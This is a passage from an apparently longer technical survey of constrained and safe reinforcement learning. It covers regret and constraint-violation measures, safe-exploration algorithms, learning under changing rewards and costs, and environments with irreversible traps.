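*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, studies learning without a simulator. The learner has to reach a state before it can try an action there, and it collects data one episode at a time. To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost. It then finds a policy by adjusting the weight on cost, as before, and runs that policy for one episode. It updates its transition estimates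 only when the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, which limits how many models the proof has to cover.

The number of episodes matches the relaxed lower bound for ordinary MDPs and the strict lower bound for learners with a simulator. The strict bound also applies to online learners because a learner with a simulator can use it to run any online algorithm, and so can do at least as well.

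The guarantee is much weaker during learning because the theorem bounds only the net violation over the whole run. The algorithm subtracts the bonus from its cost estimates, which makes them too low, so its early policies can exceed the limit. For strict feasibility, it also tightens the limit slightly so that later episodes with costs below the original limit can offset the early excess.

This affects the returned policy too, because it is a mixture of the policies from all episodes. Suppose the cost limit is 5, the first 100 of 10,000 episodes have an expected cost of 9, and the rest have an expected cost of 4.95. The mixture's expected cost is about 4.99, so it satisfies strict feasibility. But a single policy drawn from the mixture has a 1 percent chance of having an expected cost of 9, and the theorem doesn't identify which policies to leave out.

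Other methods keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode if they start with a known safe policy. Their regret over K episodes is on the order of √K. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends these guarantees to linear models.

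## Reward lost and limits broken during learning

When learning happens in a simulator, only the returned policy matters. A sensor that learns in the field uses real power in every episode, so its owner also cares how much reward it loses and how far it exceeds the limit during learning.

### Regret and two kinds of violation

Suppose the learner follows policy π_k in episode k, for K episodes. V_r(π) is again a policy's expected total reward. V_c(π) is now its expected total *cost*, which must not exceed a limit τ, and π\* is the best policy within that limit. The standard measures are

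regret = Σ (V_r(π\*) − V_r(π_k))

net violation = max{0, Σ (V_c(π_k) − τ)}

positive violation = Σ max{0, V_c(π_k) − τ}

where each sum runs over all K episodes.

Suppose the costs of four episodes, relative to the limit, are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The net violation is their sum, 0. The positive violation counts negative values as 0, so it is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The sensor in the previous section similarly alternates between costs 1 above and 1 below its limit. If each of its 506 fast and 494 slow policies ran for one episode, the net violation would be 12 and the positive violation would be 506.

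Regret can also understate losses, because an unsafe policy may earn more than π\* in some episodes and offset its losses in others. The sensor earns 10 when it sends fast and 0 when it sends slowly, while π\* earns 5, and the sensor's total regret is −60. *Positive regret*, which counts only the episodes where the policy earns less than π\*, is 2,470.

Net violation is a suitable measure for a battery, which only has to supply the total, but not for a car. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) points out that avoiding one collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Even positive violation is the same for 100 episodes that exceed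 the limit by 1 as for 10,000 that exceed it by 0.01.

### Optimism about reward and cost

A learner that is allowed to break the limit while learning doesn't need a safe policy to start from. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyze OptCMDP, an algorithm that is optimistic about both reward and cost. In each episode, it follows the policy that would do best in the most favourable CMDP consistent with the data. This optimism never rules out π\*, because its lowest plausible cost is no higher than its true cost, but it can allow policies that exceed the limit.

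Suppose that after n tries the learner knows an action's cost to within 1/√n. It keeps using the action while the estimate minus 1/√n is within the limit, so the true cost can exceed the limit by at most 2/√n. If the action is really 0.1 over the limit, the learner drops it after about 400 tries, with a total violation of about 40. Over K tries, the total violation is at most 4√K.

A similar argument for all states and actions shows that positive regret and positive violation both grow at most on the order of √K. The two bounds have the same order because the learner's errors about cost and reward shrink at the same rate.

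OptCMDP has to solve a large linear program in every episode. Efroni and colleagues also analyze algorithms that need less computation and penalize cost, as the sensor's algorithm does, but they could bound only ordinary regret and net violation for them. They left open whether such methods could have stronger guarantees. Zuo and colleagues report that later methods achieve √K bounds on both positive measures.

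*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives a method that deliberately lets steps under the limit offset steps over it, in a process that runs continuously without resets. The learner keeps a running total of how far it is over or under the limit and treats this total as part of the state. While the total is under, extra cost carries no penalty. Once it is over, the penalty for each further unit of cost rises with the total, up to a cap. Over K steps, regret and net violation are both on the order of √K, whereas earlier methods that were practical to compute had K^(2/3) under the same broad conditions. The method suits a sensor that can use power it saved last month, but not braking in a car, where earlier safe driving can't make up for a collision.

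### Mixing with a safe action

To avoid violations altogether, the learner has to be pessimistic about cost and needs something safe to do at the start. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest case, which has no states. In every round, the learner chooses the probability of taking each action, and the expected cost of this choice must never exceed τ. The learner knows one safe action, whose expected cost c₀ is below τ.

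Suppose the limit is 0.3, the safe action counts 0.1 toward it, and a more rewarding action could count as much as 0.5. The learner can take the more rewarding action half the time, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Once its data show that this action counts at most 0.35, the learner can take the action 80 percent of the time.

The safe action's margin is g = τ − c₀, and w is the amount by which the other action's highest plausible cost exceeds the limit. The safe action's share must be at least w/(w + g), which is about w/g when w is small. Since w shrinks like 1/√n as data accumulate, the total reward lost is on the order of √K/g, so halving the margin doubles the loss.

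A pessimistic learner can also exclude the best policy and then never collect the data needed to readmit it. Pacchiano and colleagues prevent this by widening the reward intervals, but not the cost intervals, by a factor of 1 + 2/g, which is 11 when g = 0.2. Some permitted mixture of the best policy and the safe action then always has a reward interval whose upper end is at least the best policy's true reward.

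They also prove that no method can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of √(AK) and 1/g², where A is the number of actions. With 4 actions, a million rounds and g = 0.01, these terms are 2,000 and 10,000. The second term doesn't grow with K, and it arises because learning starts from an action that leaves little room to explore.

### Starting from a safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021; not the Liu, Li and Yang of the 2026 paper in earlier sections) applies the same approach to CMDPs. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy whose expected cost c₀ is known to be below the limit τ. It repeats this policy until even a pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost is below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. It then follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose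 pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The regret is on the order of

(H³/g) √(S³AK),

plus a term that doesn't grow with K, except through logarithms, and is proportional to 1/g² when g is below 1. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and g = 1, the main term is about 2.2 million times √K. An episode can't lose more than 10, so this bound is informative only after about 50 billion episodes, even without its constants. Its main value is in showing that zero violation is compatible with √K regret.

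DOPE (Bura and colleagues, 2022) reduced the dependence on the number of states, but the main term still grows as 1/g, as Zuo and Stradi (2026) report in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*.

### A safer starting point, even when rewards change

In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi removed g from the main term. The Slater constant ζ, the largest margin any policy can have, may be much larger than g. For example, an operator's current policy might use almost the whole cost allowance when another policy would use only half.

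Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a large margin, ignoring reward. It tries the policy that could have the largest margin, mixing it with the known safe policy as needed. It stops when it has a policy whose proven margin is at least half of the largest margin still plausible. It then uses this policy as its safe option while it pursues reward. The regret is on the order of

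√K/ζ + 1/(gζ).

With K = 1,000,000, g = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, this is 11,000. Using the original safe policy throughout would give √K/g, or 100,000.

The rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs must stay fixed. The benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight that satisfies the limit. With high probability, every episode satisfies the limit.

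Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe method can do better, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For the first term, they compare two environments. In one, the most rewarding action exactly meets the safety limit, and in the other it exceeds the limit by about 1/√K. The learner can't reliably tell the two environments apart in K episodes. To be safe in both, it has to take other actions with probability about 1/(ζ√K) in every episode, which adds up to about √K/ζ over K episodes.

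For the second term, two rewarding actions swap costs between the environments, so the action with the large margin differs between them. Until the learner knows which action that is, it can take the two with a combined probability of only about g/ζ. Each try gives about ζ² of information, so an episode gives about gζ, and telling the environments apart takes about 1/(gζ) episodes. If the starting policy already has the largest possible margin, this number becomes the 1/g² of Pacchiano and colleagues.

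MA-OPS picks one of its two policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. "Zero violation" here means that the expected cost, averaged over that draw, stays within the limit. If the limit is 5, the safe policy has an expected cost of 3, and the other policy's could be as high as 7, MA-OPS may run the other policy in half the episodes, each with an expected cost of up to 7. OptPess-LP avoids this problem because each policy it runs satisfies the limit by itself.

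### Margins that shrink

A learner given only a guarantee that a safe policy exists can't rule out violations, but it can reduce them by aiming for a stricter limit at first and relaxing it as it collects data.

The second algorithm in the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, takes as input the cost c₀ of some safe policy, but not the policy itself. It adds a shrinking margin to its estimate of cost. Over the whole run, these margins together offset the early violations, so net violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K. The constant can be very large, since its main factor, H⁵S³A/g², is 500 million for 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and g = 1.

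Offsetting total error with total margin doesn't work for positive violation. Suppose the errors in two episodes are 0.3 and 0.1, and the margin is 0.2 in both. The totals match, but the first episode still exceeds the limit by 0.1. FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo, Wang and He, therefore keeps the margin at least as large as the error in every episode after an initial period. If e_k is the error in episode k and ε_k the margin, then in outline

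violation in episode k ≤ max{0, e_k − ε_k}

reward lost in episode k ≤ e_k + (H/ζ) ε_k.

The slowest-shrinking error in the analysis falls as k^(−1/6), so the margin can't shrink any faster. Positive violation then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, while positive regret grows as K^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 100,000 over a million episodes, or 0.1 per episode, compared with 0.001 per episode if regret grew as √K. Reducing the average regret to 0.01 would take a trillion episodes at the K^(5/6) rate, compared with 10,000 at the √K rate.

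The near-constant violation may also be large, because the proof allows any violation during an initial period whose length grows with at least the ninth power of H. In experiments on random CMDPs with 20 states, FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero, while those of two comparison methods kept growing. But to avoid excessive caution, the experiments used margins 100,000 times smaller than the theory requires, so they show that shrinking margins can work but don't test the theorem.

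Stradi and colleagues' algorithm CV-OPS also starts without a known safe policy. It first searches for one, breaking the limit if necessary, and then mixes it with more rewarding policies. Its positive violation is on the order of 1/ζ⁴, which is 10,000 when ζ is 0.1. Its regret grows as √K, as it does for the methods with a known safe policy, but with a factor of 1/ζ² when ζ is below 1.

### Limits on every action

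Mixing doesn't help if every action has to be safe. For example, giving a toxic dose to only half the patients doesn't make it acceptable.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies decisions described by several numbers, such as the amounts of power sent to different districts. The expected loss is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights. The safety constraint limits another weighted sum that depends on the same weights. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first makes random decisions in a small region that is safe for any plausible weights. It then picks the most promising decision among those it can certify as safe.

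Let Δ be the distance between the best safe decision's safety value and the limit. If Δ is positive and known, on the order of (ln K)/Δ² rounds of exploration are enough to certify that the decision is safe. The regret is then on the order of √K, as it would be without a safety limit.

If the best decision is exactly at the safety limit, the learner can only get close to it. After N rounds of exploration, its estimate of the limit is still off by about 1/√N, and it loses about that much reward in each later round. The total loss over K rounds is about N + K/√N, and the two terms are equal when N is K^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 10,000 rounds of exploration and a total loss of about 20,000, whereas a loss of √K would be 1,000. The K^(2/3) bound also applies when the learner doesn't know Δ.

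The √K guarantee requires a positive Δ. The set of possible decisions is convex and the loss is linear, so Δ can be positive only if the best safe decision would also be best without the limit. Whenever the limit lowers the best achievable reward, the guarantee is K^(2/3).

Amani and colleagues left open whether this rate could be improved. Pacchiano and colleagues cite a method by Moradipari and coauthors, also from 2019, that has regret on the order of √K when the limit applies to every action. The method requires a convex set of decisions that includes a safe origin, so that the learner can scale a decision down towards the origin. Scaling down has much the same effect as mixing but keeps each action safe.

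### Unsafe states

An action can also be safe now but lead somewhere unsafe later, as with the rover's slide into cell 5. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) treats this case when moves have random outcomes. Every move from one state to the next has a safety cost, which must not exceed the limit.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. It certifies an action only if every move that could result is within the limit and every state it could lead to is certified for the next step. To be certified, a state needs at least one certified action. The learner must therefore know which states each action could lead to, though it doesn't need to know their probabilities. It may never try the best action if it wrongly believes that action could lead to an unsafe state, and if it overlooks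 an unsafe state, it may enter it.

The learner also needs a known set of safe states and actions to start from. Its margin Δ_c is the gap between the limit and the highest known safety cost in that set, minus an allowance for how much safety can differ between the possible results of one action. The regret is on the order of √K/Δ_c. Shi and colleagues prove that no safe method can guarantee less than the larger of

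dH√K/(16√2) and H/(24Δ_c²),

where d is the number of features that describe a move. With d = 5, H = 10 and a million episodes, the first is about 2,200. The second is about 42 when Δ_c = 0.1 and about 4,200 when Δ_c = 0.01. As in the bandit problem, the inverse-square term is a price for starting with little room.

The upper bound also requires, among other things, that actions with similar features have similar rewards and lead to similar states later. Otherwise the learner could certify an action very close to the best one and still earn much less.

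### The results side by side

The table leaves out logarithms and every quantity except K and the margins. K is the number of episodes, rounds or steps, and the margins are assumed to be at most 1. "Zero" means zero with high probability.

| Method | What the learner needs | Regret | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues | some policy within the limit exists | √K, positive | √K, positive |
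| Pricing methods, Efroni and colleagues | some policy has a margin | √K | √K, net |
| Continuous run, Yu and colleagues | the value of a margin some policy has | √K | √K, net |
| OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues | the cost of some safe policy | √K/g | constant, net |
| CV-OPS, Stradi and colleagues | some policy has a margin | √K/ζ² + 1/ζ⁴ | 1/ζ⁴, positive |
| FlexDOME, Zuo and colleagues | the value of a margin some policy has | K^(5/6), positive | near-constant, positive |
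| OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues | a safe policy with margin g | √K/g + 1/g² | zero in every episode |
| MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi | a safe policy with margin g | √K/ζ + 1/(gζ) | zero in every episode, averaged over the draw |
| Bandit mixing, Pacchiano and colleagues | a safe action with margin g | √K/g | zero in every round, averaged over the draw |
| Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues | a safe region; best decision a known distance inside the limit | √K | zero for every action |
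| Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues | a safe region only | K^(2/3) | zero for every action |
| Backward certification, Shi and colleagues | safe states and actions with margin Δ_c; possible next states | √K/Δ_c | zero at every step |

### From low regret to a good policy

A policy drawn at random from K episodes with total regret R loses R/K on average, but that average may not describe any single policy. The sensor has negative regret, yet 494 of its policies earn nothing and the other 506 break the limit.

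Positive measures are more informative because good episodes can't offset bad ones. Suppose positive regret is at most 10√K. After a million episodes, the average loss is at most 0.01, so at most a tenth of the policies can lose more than 0.1. If positive violation has the same bound, at most a tenth can exceed the limit by more than 0.1. A policy drawn at random therefore stays within both margins with probability at least 0.8. With five independent draws, the chance that none does is at most about 0.03 percent. The operator still has to test the five policies to find a good one, and some tests may break the limit.

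Using the *latest* policy is more convenient, but low average regret doesn't guarantee that this policy is good. Suppose an algorithm follows the best policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other perfect squares, when it follows one that earns 1 less reward. By episode K, it has done this at most √K times, so its regret is at most √K, or 1/√K per episode. An operator who stops after 10,000 episodes and keeps the latest policy gets the worse one.

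A guarantee of *last-iterate convergence* applies to the latest policy itself. Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier often lack one because a small change in the multiplier can switch the policy from one extreme to the other. FlexDOME reduces these swings by adding a reward for randomness and a penalty on large multipliers. For example, suppose the sensor chooses one setting for each episode. With a multiplier of 4.8, it would always send fast and exceed the limit by 1. With a randomness reward of weight 1, it would send fast about 60 percent of the time and exceed the limit by only 0.2, which a small safety margin could cover.

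With settings chosen for a target accuracy ε, after on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε⁴ episodes, FlexDOME's latest policy loses at most on the order of ε in reward and stays within the limit. That expression is about 23,000 for ε = 0.1 and 460 million for ε = 0.01. A policy drawn at random from those produced by a method with √K regret needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes, which is 100 for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01, but its guarantee holds only on average. According to Zuo and colleagues, earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees had positive regret and positive violation that both grew as K^(6/7) or faster.

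None of these conversions works if the rewards keep changing. MA-OPS can have low regret over a million episodes and still produce a policy that gets little reward in the next episode. The evidence it gathered about safety remains valid, because the costs still follow the same distribution.

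## Learning when rewards and costs change for part of the run

MA-OPS can handle rewards that change in every episode because the costs always follow the same distribution. If the costs can also change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than K, the number of episodes. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009) for a common benchmark, the best single policy in hindsight that satisfies the limit on average over the whole run.

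### Two futures that start the same way

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024) show the difficulty with a two-phase example in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*. Suppose a learner has 10,000 episodes and two actions, one bold and one cautious. Costs are measured relative to the limit, so a negative cost is below the limit.

| Episodes | Bold action | Cautious action |
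| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5,000 | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 0, cost −0.25 |
| Last 5,000, with a refund | reward 0, cost −1 | reward 0, cost −0.25 |
| Last 5,000, without a refund | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 0, cost just below 0 |

If there is a refund, a policy that is always bold earns 5,000 and meets the limit on average, because its costs cancel out. To earn close to 5,000, the learner must be bold in nearly all of the first 5,000 episodes. If no refund follows, it is almost 5,000 over the limit and cannot make up the difference.

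The learner can't tell the two futures apart until halfway through. To guard against getting no refund, it can be bold only about 1,000 times in the first half, since 4,000 cautious episodes save 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000. If the refund then arrives, the learner has earned a fifth of what the benchmark earned. In general, the fraction is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest margin that one policy can keep in every episode. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a larger fraction if its violation, even its net violation, grows more slowly than K.

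Mannor and colleagues also work out what a learner can achieve when there is one limit. In their example, the environment has two conditions. The best reward per round within the limit is 1 if the first condition always holds and 0 if the second always does. When each holds half the time, the best fixed policy in hindsight earns 1 per round, but a learner can guarantee at most 1/2, the average of the values for the two conditions.

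*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm with a rate of √K when only the rewards change, even with very large state spaces. The previous efficient method for this setting had a rate of K^(3/4).

### Measuring the change

The impossibility result allows the costs to keep changing throughout the run. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, obtain guarantees that weaken gradually as the amount of change increases. They measure change by the *corruption* C. For rewards, it is

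C_r = min over r of Σ ‖r_k − r‖₁,

where r_k lists the mean reward of every state-action pair in episode k, and r is a list that stays the same in all episodes. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs. The corruption of the costs is similar, and C is the larger of the two. The transition probabilities must not change.

Suppose there are 20 state-action pairs, and the means differ from their settled values only in the first 100 of K = 10,000 episodes. For each pair, the fixed value closest to the means over the whole run is their median, which is the settled value. If every mean is off by 1 in those first 100 episodes, which is the largest possible error, then C is 100 × 20 × 1 = 2,000. If every mean is off by 0.05 instead, C is 100, the same as √K. C stays the same however long the run continues after the environment settles.

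Their algorithm, NS-SOPS, is optimistic about both reward and cost, like OptCMDP, but uses wider intervals. After N visits to a state-action pair, each interval extends on either side of the observed average by

√(ln(2mKSA/δ) / (2N)) + C/N + C/K,

up to a maximum of 1. This is the formula for costs, with m limits, S states and A actions. The square root allows for noise. C/N is the most that corrupted readings could have shifted an average of N readings, and C/K allows for the difference between the settled values and the averages over the whole run, which the benchmark uses.

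With C = 100, K = 10,000, one limit and δ = 0.05, the three terms after 1,000 visits are about 0.09, 0.10 and 0.01. With C = 2,000, the interval rules out nothing for at least the first 2,500 visits.

With high probability, regret and positive violation are both on the order of √K + C. This is consistent with the impossibility result because C can grow in proportion to K. In the example with a refund, the bold action's cost is 1 for half the run and −1 for the other half, so C is at least 10,000.

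The simplified bound leaves out some large factors. The full version multiplies C by SA ln K, which is about 184 in the 20-pair example. The corruption term is then about 18,400 when C = 100 and 368,000 when C = 2,000, before constants. If an episode has five steps that each cost at most 1, the total violation over 10,000 episodes can't exceed 50,000, so the bound is uninformative at C = 2,000. It is more useful over longer runs. With C = 2,000 and ten million episodes, the corruption term is about 0.06 per episode.

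### Violations after the change has ended

TVSafeOpt subtracts its drift bound from its lower bounds on safety, so allowing for change makes it more cautious. NS-SOPS becomes less cautious because it subtracts a similar allowance from its cost estimates. More corruption therefore makes costs look lower, and the algorithm admits more policies that break the limit.

This continues after the environment settles. Suppose an action's settled cost is 0.1 over the limit, and the observed average is correct. Without an allowance for corruption, the learner needs about 800 tries before its optimistic estimate is over the limit. With an allowance for C = 100, it needs about 2,750 tries, even though the change ended after episode 100. The theorem limits the total violation, but not when it occurs or how large it is in any one episode.

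A learner could instead *add* the allowance to its cost estimates. That would make it cautious, but it would need a known safe policy to start from and a reliable upper limit on C. Even then, the protection would apply only under the settled costs, since a policy that is safe under them might not have been safe in the first 100 episodes.

### When C is unknown

An operator rarely knows C in advance. If the learner uses too low a value for C, the violation bound still holds, but the learner may exclude the best policy and lose more reward. If the value is too high, the violation bound grows with the overestimate.

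Stradi and colleagues therefore run several copies of NS-SOPS, each with a different guess, such as 2, 4 or 8, with the guesses doubling from one copy to the next. For 10,000 episodes, this takes 14 copies. In each episode, a master procedure called Lag-FTRL picks one copy at random, follows its policy and gives the resulting data only to that copy. It scores the copies by their reward minus a penalty for estimated positive violation, and gradually picks those with better scores more often. The penalty must be high enough that breaking the limit never produces a net gain. With five steps, one limit and a Slater constant of 0.25, the penalty is 24 units of reward per unit of violation.

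The master algorithm keeps the √K + C rate without needing C as an input, but the bound also grows with the square of the number of constraints. The procedure needs the Slater constant or a positive lower bound on it.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, avoid the master procedure in problems without states. They count only changes in *costs* towards C, so rewards can keep changing without weakening the guarantee. If the learner sees the cost of every action after each round, including those it didn't take, regret and positive violation are again on the order of √K + C. For 20 actions, one limit, C = 100, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the violation bound is about 7,400 out of a possible 10,000. About 1,100 of that comes from corruption, and the rest allows for noise.

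If the learner sees only the cost of the action it took, corrupted early readings can lead it to stop choosing a good action, and it may then never collect the data to correct them. The algorithm therefore starts by trying every action √K times. Positive violation stays on the order of √K + C, but the regret bound rises to √K + C√K. With C = 100 and K = 10,000, the second term alone is 10,000, as much reward as the learner could lose in the whole run. The paper conjectures that some increase in regret is unavoidable, but nobody has proved it.

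### Algorithms for both fixed and changing costs

*Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms have one guarantee for costs that follow a fixed distribution and a weaker one for costs that change arbitrarily. They don't estimate C, and the user doesn't need to know which case applies. *Online Learning in CMDPs* (Stradi, Germano and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such algorithm for CMDPs, but it needs the rewards and costs of every state and action after each episode. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement with PDB-PS.

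Like the sensor's algorithm, PDB-PS adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after each episode. It scores policies by their reward minus the multiplier times their cost. Bernasconi and colleagues show that low regret on this score over the whole run is not enough to keep violations low.

In one of their examples, the run has three stages. Let each last 3,000 rounds. One action earns 1 per round only in the first stage, and another earns 1 per round only in the second. Both exactly meet the limit in the first two stages, but in the third they earn nothing and exceed it by 0.25. A third, cautious action never earns anything and always stays 0.25 below the limit.

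Suppose the multiplier is 0 until the third stage and 4 from then on. A learner that takes the right action in each of the first two stages scores 6,000. It can then take a bad action throughout the third stage, losing 3,000, and still finish with 3,000. Always taking the cautious action would also have scored 3,000, all of it in the third stage. No other fixed action does better, so the learner has no regret over the whole run, yet it has exceeded the limit by a total of 750.

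PDB-PS prevents this by keeping regret low over every interval of episodes. It mixes a little uniform randomness into each policy update, so it never drops an action completely and can return to it quickly.

With fixed cost distributions, regret and net violation are on the order of √K. Net violation stays on the order of √K under arbitrary changes, but the learner is then only guaranteed a fraction of the benchmark's reward on the order of ρ/(ρ + H), where H is the number of steps per episode. For ρ = 0.25 and H = 5, ρ/(ρ + H) is about 5 percent.

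These results also require a very long run. The condition on ρ is

ρ ≥ H√(112m) / K^(1/8).

With one limit and the largest possible margin, ρ = H, this takes about 157 million episodes. With ρ = 0.25 and H = 5, it takes about 4 × 10¹⁸. In shorter runs, the guarantee for fixed cost distributions is on the order of K^(3/4), and the fraction guaranteed under arbitrary changes does not apply.

If rewards and costs change for even a few episodes before the environment settles, the guarantee for fixed distributions doesn't formally apply. The learner may still do well in practice, but the theorem then guarantees only a fraction of the best reward. The guarantee for NS-SOPS weakens gradually instead, because 100 slightly different episodes add only a little to C.

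PDB-PS can recover the √K rates under arbitrary changes if the benchmark policy must meet the limit in every episode. This comparison is less demanding because it excludes the best settled policy if that policy would have exceeded the limit in just one of the first 100 episodes, even though it would have been safe in the other 9,900. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses an intermediate benchmark, which must meet its budget over every window of a given length.

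Two later papers give methods that don't need a policy with a positive margin. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives a best-of-both-worlds method with guarantees for positive violation. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds both regret and positive violation by √K. When costs change arbitrarily, the impossibility result means such bounds are possible only against a weaker benchmark than the best policy that meets the limit on average.

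### One benchmark policy or many

All the benchmarks above are *static*, meaning they use one policy for the whole run. A *dynamic* benchmark follows the best policy for each episode subject to that episode's limit. Ding and Lavaei (2022) use a dynamic benchmark in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, as do Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*.

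Either the static or the dynamic benchmark can be higher. In the future with a refund, the static benchmark earns 5,000. The dynamic benchmark earns only 1,000, because its policy has to meet the limit in every episode and so can take the bold action only a fifth of the time in the first half. But suppose there are two safe actions, one that earns 1 per episode only in the first half of the run and another that does so only in the second. The best fixed policy then earns 5,000, while the dynamic benchmark switches actions halfway and earns 10,000.

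Both papers measure change with a *variation budget* B, which adds up the differences between consecutive episodes. B includes changes in transition probabilities, which NS-SOPS doesn't allow. A permanent switch adds to B only once, but C grows with every episode spent away from the reference values. For example, if the mean reward and cost of all 20 pairs shift permanently by 0.05, C is 100 when the shift happens after 100 of 10,000 episodes and 5,000 when it happens halfway through. With five steps per episode, B is 0.5 in both cases under Wei and colleagues' definition. A method based on B therefore suits a late, permanent change better.

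However, these methods learn more slowly. If Ding and Lavaei's algorithm is given the variation budgets and a margin that is achievable in every episode, its regret and net violation grow as K^(2/3). Wei and colleagues prove zero net violation with regret of order K^(4/5) when B is known and K^(8/9) when it isn't. For 10,000 episodes, these three rates are about 464, 1,585 and 3,594, compared with 100 for √K.

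The zero-violation result also holds only when K is large enough. For 20 state-action pairs, five steps and a margin of 1, the condition in the theorem for known B requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes.

The rates are slower partly because both algorithms restart periodically, whether or not anything has changed. With K = 10,000 and B = 0.5, Wei and colleagues' algorithm resets its estimates about every 400 episodes. If the environment settles after episode 100, the algorithm still discards its estimates more than 20 times.

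## Environments where mistakes cannot be undone

In some environments, a learner can lose all its future reward after a single mistake because it can neither start over nor rely on a known way back. By contrast, a learner that breaks a limit in one episode of a CMDP starts over in the next, and the Mars rover entered only states with a certified way back.

### Two doors

Suppose a learner has to go through one of two doors and can never come back out. Behind one it earns 1 in every round, and behind the other it earns 0. The good door is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, and the learner has no information about which one it is in.

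If the learner opens the left door with probability p, its expected loss per round is 1 − p in one environment and p in the other. The larger of these is at least 1/2, so its expected total loss over 1,000 rounds is at least 500 in one of the two environments. Leike (2016) uses this example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* to show that no learner can guarantee *sublinear* regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds) in every environment.

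A *trap* is a state that makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, however well the learner acts afterwards. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Some episodic bounds don't require a reset between episodes. They compare each episode with the best policy from the state in which earlier episodes left the learner, so falling into a trap counts against the learner only once. Kosoy adds that learners designed for such bounds in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

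Now suppose the learner can also stay outside and earn 0.3 per round. Staying outside is safe in both environments but loses 0.7 per round. Opening a door at random loses only 0.5 on average, but half the time it leads into the trap. In the earlier drug example, a clinic could learn from one patient how to treat the next. Here the learner gets only one trial, so it can't use the result to choose better.

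### Optimal from wherever the learner ends up

A weaker goal is to do as well as possible from the current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal. Let h be everything the learner has seen and done so far. V(h) is the learner's expected future reward after h, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\*(h) is the most that any policy could expect after the same history. A learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a given class, the gap V\*(h) − V(h) tends to zero over time. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the average gap over all rounds so far tends to zero. If the learner or environment behaves randomly, this convergence must occur with probability 1. The class usually contains every environment that a computer program could simulate.

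The earlier algorithm that chose badly only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would be weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal, because its gap rises again in each of those episodes.

A learner that has gone through the wrong door satisfies both definitions, because every policy earns 0 from there and so V\*(h) and V(h) are both zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say it seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where mistakes cannot be undone.

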